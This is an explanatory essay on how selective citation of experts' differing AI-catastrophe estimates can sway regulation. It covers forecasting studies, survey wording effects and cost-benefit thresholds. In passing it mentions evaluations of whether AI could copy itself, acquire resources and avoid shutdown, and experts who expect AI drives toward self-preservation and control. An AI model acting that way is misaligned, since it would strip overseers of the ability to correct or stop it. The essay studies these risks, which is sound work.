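# How expert disagreement about AI risk is used to delay or justify regulation, and decision rules that resist it

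## What experts disagree about, and why it matters to regulators

Experts disagree so widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction that people on opposite sides of a proposed law can both quote qualified experts in support. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, published a study of 22 people who had spent eight weeks debating the question. At the end, the median member of the "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The median member of the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of about 170.

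The study defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, world output stays under $1 trillion a year or population stays under one million. A legislator who heard only from the first group would think the chance of this was one in five, while a legislator who heard only from the second would think it was about one in 830, even though neither group had lied.

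### Eight weeks of argument

AI specialists and generalist forecasters in a forecasting tournament had four months, and an incentive, to persuade one another. Neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) later tested that explanation with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

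The organisers recruited eleven sceptics who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on shorter-range questions, and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first of them. Everyone read background material and argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study, and concerned participants 31.

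The forecasts changed very little, with the sceptical median rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned median falling from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents.

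This kind of stubbornness also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned) of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, a category that included mass death and collapsed well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed about speed, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future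 in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. This gap reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. More data can help with factual and causal disagreements, but it is much less clear that it can help with the other two kinds.

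The organisers of the 2024 study chose people because they disagreed, so its figures cannot show how many experts hold each view. The large surveys are better for that. The forecasts also date from April and May 2023, which makes them old for this field.

### What a probability of catastrophe is

A forecaster who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 20% considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. For river floods or car crashes, an analyst can get such a number by counting past events. There are no past AI-caused extinctions to count, so the forecaster's number has to express how strongly they think the available evidence supports that outcome. This is a legitimate use of probability, even for an event that can happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a crime investigation, in which the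 evidence may support one suspect's guilt more strongly than another's.

Waiting won't settle which forecast is right either. The sceptical forecast gives a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned forecast gives 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by odds of only about 5 to 4. Forecasters' past accuracy is of limited help because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less.

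Experts may also disagree partly because they interpret the question differently. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates randomness from ignorance using the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The certainty of rolling a star is one in six, since only one side definitely has one. Its plausibility is four in six, since only two sides definitely lack one. Its likelihood is one in three, going by the sides seen so far. An expert who gives a single figure for AI catastrophe could mean any of the three.

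Lohn expresses this point as a formula. An expert's stated probability of catastrophe is C/(C+N), where C is the expert's certainty that catastrophe will occur and N the certainty that it will not. C, N and the expert's remaining ignorance add up to one. An expert with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 will say 0.1%, while an expert with the same C but N = 0.0015 will say 25%. Those are roughly the medians with which the two groups began, so in principle they could have seen equally strong evidence for catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap between their estimates could have come entirely from the evidence against it. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility. Based on the arguments the groups gave, he thinks they also differed on the case for catastrophe.

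Agreement would not be enough to make a number right either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers one survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of those same experts.

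The full set of estimates that a group gives for one question is its expert distribution, and there are several honest ways to summarise it. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the answer of the person in the middle. The tails are the few extreme answers at either end. The final forecasts in the 2024 study show how far apart these can be:

| Group | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
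|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% | 55% |

The sceptical mean is nearly four times the sceptical median because a few higher answers raise it. In a group of eleven, one answer of 2% adds 0.18 points to the mean, which is more than the median itself. For all 22 people together, the mean is about 12% and the median is 2.2%. Neither is a good estimate of what experts in general think, given how the organisers picked the groups. Still, a speaker could truthfully quote one in a million, 2.2%, 12% or 55% from the same study.

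"Tail" can also mean the worst outcomes that a person considers possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a structured survey of 272 experts, found that their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

### From a probability to a rule

A regulator cannot decide what to do from a probability alone. It also needs a decision rule, a procedure fixed beforehand for turning evidence into a regulatory act. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) marks land on American flood maps as high-risk if a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year would cover it. The 1% threshold is a policy choice. FEMA's *Online LOMC* guidance puts a home's chance of flood damage in a high-risk area at 26% over a thirty-year mortgage, which is the 1% annual chance compounded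 over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Federal rules require mortgage holders in these areas to buy flood insurance, though about a quarter of flood claims have historically come from outside them.

An owner who thinks the flood map is wrong carries the burden of proof, meaning the duty to show safety or harm and the consequences of failing to show it. In most cases she has to hire a licensed surveyor or engineer to certify the elevation of her property. Until FEMA accepts the evidence, the map stands as the default assumption. A sympathetic hydrologist's opinion that the neighbourhood looks dry is not enough to change her property's status. This makes the flood line a fairly resistant rule, meaning that its result changes little when an interested party picks which experts are heard. It helps greatly that surveyors can measure the height of the ground.

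A regulation's action threshold is the probability of harm above which the regulation is worth its cost. In the simplest case, a rule costs C and fully prevents a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. The rule is worth its cost when p × H is greater than C, so the threshold is C/H. With invented figures, a $10 billion rule that would prevent a $1 trillion disaster has a threshold of 1%. Estimates of 0.12% and 20% fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the choice of expert determines whether the rule is justified. If the rule cost only $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both estimates would justify it.

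People can disagree widely about risk and still agree about policy. Several sceptics in the 2024 study made this point. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues more generally that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also says the burden of proof depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of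 catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Engineers at the booster rocket supplier advised against launching in the cold, but NASA officials objected and the supplier's managers overruled the engineers, who in effect had to prove the launch unsafe.

For AI, Price suggests a very rough ceiling on acceptable risk of one in 10 million, borrowed from commercial aviation. Even the lowest final forecast in the 2024 study is ten times higher than that. One objection is that a ceiling this low would forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts this worry in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His argument is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it is much less helpful for deciding which regulations are worth having, since that also depends on what they cost and whether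 they work.

### Sincere disagreement and its uses

People arguing about AI policy often confuse four things that call for different responses: sincere disagreement, selective citation, manufactured doubt and flat denial. The 22 participants disagreed sincerely. They worked through each other's arguments, could summarise them well and still made very different forecasts. Selective citation means quoting only the experts, surveys or statistics that favour a conclusion already chosen. A lobbyist does this by telling a committee that forecasters put the risk at 0.12% and leaving out the 20%, and a campaigner does it by citing only the 20%. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a settled question look open by funding or promoting research and spokespeople, as the tobacco industry did over smoking and cancer. Flat denial is the bare assertion that there is no risk. Even the sceptical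 group did not go that far, since its lowest forecast was above zero.

Discussion and better evidence can sometimes narrow a sincere disagreement. They do little to prevent selective citation, which works even when every expert involved is honest. Accusing someone of manufacturing doubt only makes sense if the question is settled, so the accusation fits poorly in debates about AI catastrophe.

*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) draws a related distinction between intellectual and politicised scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Scepticism is intellectual when people raise doubts to understand the question better, and politicised when they voice doubts in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. Someone can make the same statement for both reasons.

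He had several reasons to expect the political kind in AI. Large companies could build the technology and would have profits to protect. The people who understand it best also build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied whether it causes cancer. Doubt about superintelligence was already common among computer scientists, who remembered earlier hype and the funding cuts that followed, so a company would not need to pay for sceptics. Some of the companies also ran search engines and social networks, which they could use to influence opinion. The uncertainty was also unusually hard to resolve, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

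Yet Baum found little politicised scepticism at the time, far less than on climate change. There were no advertising campaigns, and the sceptics mostly did not attack the people they disagreed with. He saw hints of politicisation among academics protecting their field's reputation and among a few technology executives. He also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, and that companies could instead profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

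*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'? (2026)* argues that AI companies fuel much of the public fear of AI, and that this fear serves them by drawing attention away from present harms and strengthening their authority over regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* doubts a similar charge. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and worries about extinction followed. Frightening lawmakers would also be risky for a company that wanted fewer rules. The second account seems more plausible as a general explanation, though it doesn't rule out that a particular executive had such a plan.

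Calls for more evidence are just as hard to interpret. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence irreplaceable for policymaking, but note that demands for more of it helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. A careful scientist and a company trying to delay regulation can use the same words, and documents that reveal the motive tend to surface late, if at all. A regulator can still check whether a quoted figure fairly represents the distribution it came from, and whether a proposed rule would give a different result if the other half of the experts had testified.

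## What surveys of AI risk found, and how they yield opposite headlines

In January 2024, journalists reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was a real result from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Within weeks, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the survey leaned towards alarm. The same answers would also have supported a headline of 9%, 16% or 19%, or one saying that most AI researchers expect the technology to turn out well.

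### One survey, four questions

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. They offered participants $50 because a pilot had shown that payment brought in many more replies.

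Every respondent had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned direct questions. The general version was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The third used the general wording but asked about the probability of this happening within 100 years.

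| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

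People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI by any route gave 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

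The question about "extremely bad" outcomes also, oddly, had the lowest mean. It should have had the highest, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category as extinction and respondents also had to assume that very capable AI exists. One likely reason for the low mean is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less room for an answer such as 60%.

### Four true headlines

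An editor with these results could run any of the following headlines, and a fact-checker would have to pass them all.

| Headline | Result behind it | Result left out |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk that runaway AI ends or disempowers humanity | 51% on the loss-of-control question | 38% on the question that everyone got |
| Most AI researchers put the risk of an AI disaster below 10% | 62% on the "extremely bad" question | 58% of the same people gave at least 5% |
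| AI researchers put the risk of runaway AI ending or disempowering humanity at 19% | Mean on the loss-of-control question | Median of 10% on the same question |
| Two in three AI researchers think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly | 68% on the five-outcome question | 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |

Comparing years yields two more headlines. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, which suggests that researchers' fears were easing. But the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which suggests that nothing had changed. Optimists can also cite the probability of an extremely good outcome. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 23%, two and a half times the mean for an extremely bad one.

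These choices appear in published papers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, cites a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. It correctly calls the figure a mean, but the median was 5%, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a global halt, cites the 38% figure and correctly states the condition attached to it.

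A fair one-sentence summary is too long for a headline. The typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something about as bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and between 38% and 51% of researchers put it at 10% or more.

### Newer surveys, from 0.08% to 62%

AI Impacts has since published its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Several other groups have run surveys with quite different questions.

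*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) reports on a survey from mid-2024. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled the attendees, who were leaders in AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the institute surveys repeatedly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

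| Survey | Asked in | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
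| Poll of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |

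### What counts as a catastrophe

The LEAP results most cleanly show how much the definition matters, because the same panel answered both kinds of question in the same three weeks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the figures were 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Changing the definition changed the answer by a factor of 12 to 62.

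The Delphi experts used a threshold between these two. They thought that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, they put all 24 above 5%. But the list includes inequality and unemployment, for which a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that the different thresholds may not be equally severe, that experts may have had different ones in mind, and that a small change in them could move a risk across the 10% line. A politician could still truthfully say that experts see a one in five chance of AI catastrophe by 2030, and most listeners would picture something far worse than a $100 billion loss.

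The same problem exists at the top of the scale. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without dying out. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The question they were asked didn't mention AI either, so a respondent who feared nuclear war could include that risk in their answer.

### Who answers

The safety leaders' median of 25% was five times the AI researchers' usual 5%. People who think a risk is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, so the gap is hardly surprising. An audience can be even less typical. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people at a Harvard book talk, which Soares gave on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The 89 people who answered both times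 had a median of 50% when they arrived and 70% when they left.

Other groups have given much lower estimates. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with those of the forecasting tournament described earlier, where superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 3%. They also cite a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, who gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

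Answers also differed between groups within the AI Impacts sample. On the extinction questions, researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. A table in the 2024 preprint makes this second gap look much larger by reporting that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. That figure must be a mistake, and would mislead even if quoted accurately, because another table puts the same group's median for the same outcome at 5%.

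### By when, and on what condition

The LEAP panel's answers also varied by date and scenario. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. A speaker could cite either 0.08% or 10% from this one set of answers, a 125-fold difference.

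To turn these conditional figures into a plain forecast, someone has to say how likely each scenario is. The institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the other two, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is

(0.23 × 10%) + (0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × somewhere from 2% to 10%),

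or roughly 4% to 8%. This is only a rough guide. It mixes averages with medians, and one reader has argued that the institute misreported the scenario answers.

Individual experts' estimates can be even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could still think extinction unlikely if he expects governments to act.

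His condition is close to the one a legislator needs when checking a risk against an action threshold, though it would be misleading in a forecast. A forecast that already assumes good regulation will understate the case for regulating.

### How people have to answer

The largest difference in any of this research came from changing how a question was put to members of the public. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that the organisers of the forecasting tournament showed one group of college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those the organisers got by asking in a different way. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

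Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same kind of error. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million would naturally type 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would end up at 5. She also knows of no other study that has found the effect. Her argument is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it does less to show that 5% is right, because asking for a percentage may push people's estimates up just as mentioning lightning pushes them down. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

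When asked about dates, AI researchers give different answers depending on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Respondents forecast a 50% chance in 34 years when asked the first way and in 17 years when asked the second. The survey also asked a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation. Respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2116 for occupations and in 2047 for tasks.

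Multiple-choice ranges can also distort results. Kestin and Soares offered their audience seven ranges, and the median answer rose 20 points, from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer before and after. The lowest range was "under 5%", so an answer from someone who believed the risk was one in a million counted as 2.5%.

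### A worst worry is not a probability

The most reassuring recent figure is that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote a response. The team sorted these responses into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each.

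Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

But the question asked people to rank their worries, so it can't show how likely they think any of them is. A homeowner who worries most about a leaking roof may still buy insurance against a flood they think is 5% likely. A researcher can likewise put extinction at 10% and name job losses first, because job losses seem nearer and more certain. Of eleven possible dangers, respondents to the AI Impacts survey were most likely to say that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern (86%), yet their median for extinction was still 5% or 10%. It also makes little sense to treat 3.4% as a sign that researchers dismiss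 a risk when even the top worry, malicious use, got only 10.6%.

The 3.4% also depends on how answers were sorted. "Alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. So were "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). AI Impacts would have counted disempowerment together with extinction if it was permanent and severe. With the 3.4%, these categories add up to 12%, though the share of people is lower if some answers fell into more than one. Some of those people weren't thinking of a catastrophe. One answer under alignment was about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shared people's interests.

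The survey is still useful to a government deciding what to work on first. Respondents worried about a wide range of problems, most of which already exist, and 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. About half also agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which is hard to square with seeing AI as a normal technology.

### The dispute over method

Some researchers think AI Impacts shouldn't have asked for these probabilities. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, and that almost any answer under that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took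 part and regretted it, because the questions left out how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the survey treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for those who would frame the risks differently.

Dietterich's objection applies to the five-outcome question but not to the three direct questions about extinction, which didn't include that assumption and had higher mean answers. Van Erven's objection about vagueness has some merit, though the one version that named a cause, loss of control, produced the highest answers. The objection about special knowledge is stronger. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI and, as far as they know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They add that such widely scattered answers can't all be close to the truth.

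Grace replies that governments have to guess about the future anyway, and that a large number of informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also says the survey disproves the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The data easily support that conclusion, which needs very little precision, but they are much weaker support for treating 5% as a measurement.

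Critics also question who answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people eager to share their opinions. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 15% of the researchers contacted responded. Among everyone contacted, the share could in principle be anywhere from about 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 5%, to about 94%, if they all would have given at least 5%.

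Grace gives several reasons to think the truth is much closer to the survey result than to either extreme. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the extinction questions drove few people away. Dietterich was among the roughly 15% who looked at the questions and left without answering any, and many of them had probably left before extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and so had no obvious reason to take part out of fear of AI, also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. This doesn't rule out bias, but it makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers responding in large numbers.

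AI Impacts' funding is also disputed. Some of it has come from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda for AI regulation. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published its survey questions, so readers can check those even though they can't check her motives.

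She concedes that experts' predictions change with the wording, that some bias from non-response may remain, and that it isn't clear what people had in mind when they answered. Some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction, so "risk of extinction" may be a misleading label for the number. She and her critics largely agree on this point.

### Why the experts disagree

None of these surveys explains why one researcher says 1% and another says 50%. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from a major AI conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical terms.

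The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool has little reason to give extinction more than a tiny probability, however the question is worded.

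Field's survey can also produce opposite headlines. In it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since the two shares total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, but a poll that sorts experts into believers and sceptics would miss the overlap.

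He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. About 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

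The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. In the Harvard audience, people who knew the arguments well arrived with much the same estimates as people who didn't.

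Field also gave each participant a short text to read. The texts ranged from a leading AI scientist's warning to an ordinary news story that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for him to say the reading caused it. The 22 people who argued for eight weeks in the earlier study barely changed their views either, which suggests that a few pages of better information would not bring the two camps together.

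## How quoting only some experts changes a decision

A lobbyist who quotes three experts out of ten may change a regulator's decision completely or not at all. The effect depends on how much the proposed rule costs, how well it works, and what the experts think.

### Ten experts and one threshold

Few regulations prevent all of a harm. Suppose a rule costs C and removes a share r of a harm of size H, which would otherwise occur with probability p. On average the rule prevents a loss of p × r × H, so it is worth having when p × r × H is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rH gives the action threshold:

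p > C / (rH)

If the rule removes all of the harm, r is 1 and the threshold is C/H, as before. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles, because a less effective rule is justified only by a larger risk. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs $6 billion and removes a fifth of a $1 trillion harm has a threshold of 6 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 3%.

Suppose ten experts put the probability of this harm at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50%. Six estimates are above the threshold and four below. An opponent of the rule invites the three experts with the lowest estimates to testify, and their average is 0.5%. A supporter invites the three with the highest, who average 30%. The rule looks like a waste of money at the first hearing and a bargain at the second, though every witness has been honest.

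There are 120 ways to choose three experts from ten. In 104 of them the average is above 3%, so three experts chosen at random would favour the rule 87% of the time. An opponent who chooses which experts to quote can use any of the other 16 combinations.

If the rule cost a tenth as much, $600 million, its threshold would be 0.3%. Nine of the ten estimates would be above that, and so would the average of any three. If it cost $60 billion, the threshold would be 30%. Only one estimate would be above that, and even the average of the three highest would only equal it. The experts disagree by a factor of 500 in all three cases, but their disagreement matters to the decision only where it straddles the threshold.

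People can be just as selective about the threshold. If the industry's economists say the rule will cost $12 billion, the threshold rises to 6% and only four of the ten experts support the rule. Claiming that the rule would remove a tenth of the harm instead of a fifth has the same effect. There is no agreed value of H for human extinction, and a large enough H brings the threshold close to zero. So a party that loses the argument about probability can still try to change the decision by disputing the cost, the rule's effectiveness or the size of the harm.

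### How true results can mislead

Citing only some scientific studies can also distort what the evidence appears to show. A computer model can measure this distortion because its designers know the true answer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses such a model to test whether the tobacco industry's methods could have worked even on policymakers who reasoned well.

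In the model, scientists compare two options, such as an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They don't know that the new one is better, and each starts with a random degree of belief that it is. Those who lean towards the new treatment try it on a set number of patients and share their results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and the process repeats.

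Policymakers in the model do no research. They start out giving the new treatment between a 0% and a 50% chance of being better, and each listens to a certain number of scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without inventing or altering any, passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

Under many settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

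His raw material is bad luck. If the new treatment really works 60% of the time, some studies will still find that it works less than half the time. For a study of n patients, where n is even, the chance of such a misleading result is the sum, over every number of successes i from 0 to n/2 − 1, of

[n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × 0.6^i × 0.4^(n − i)

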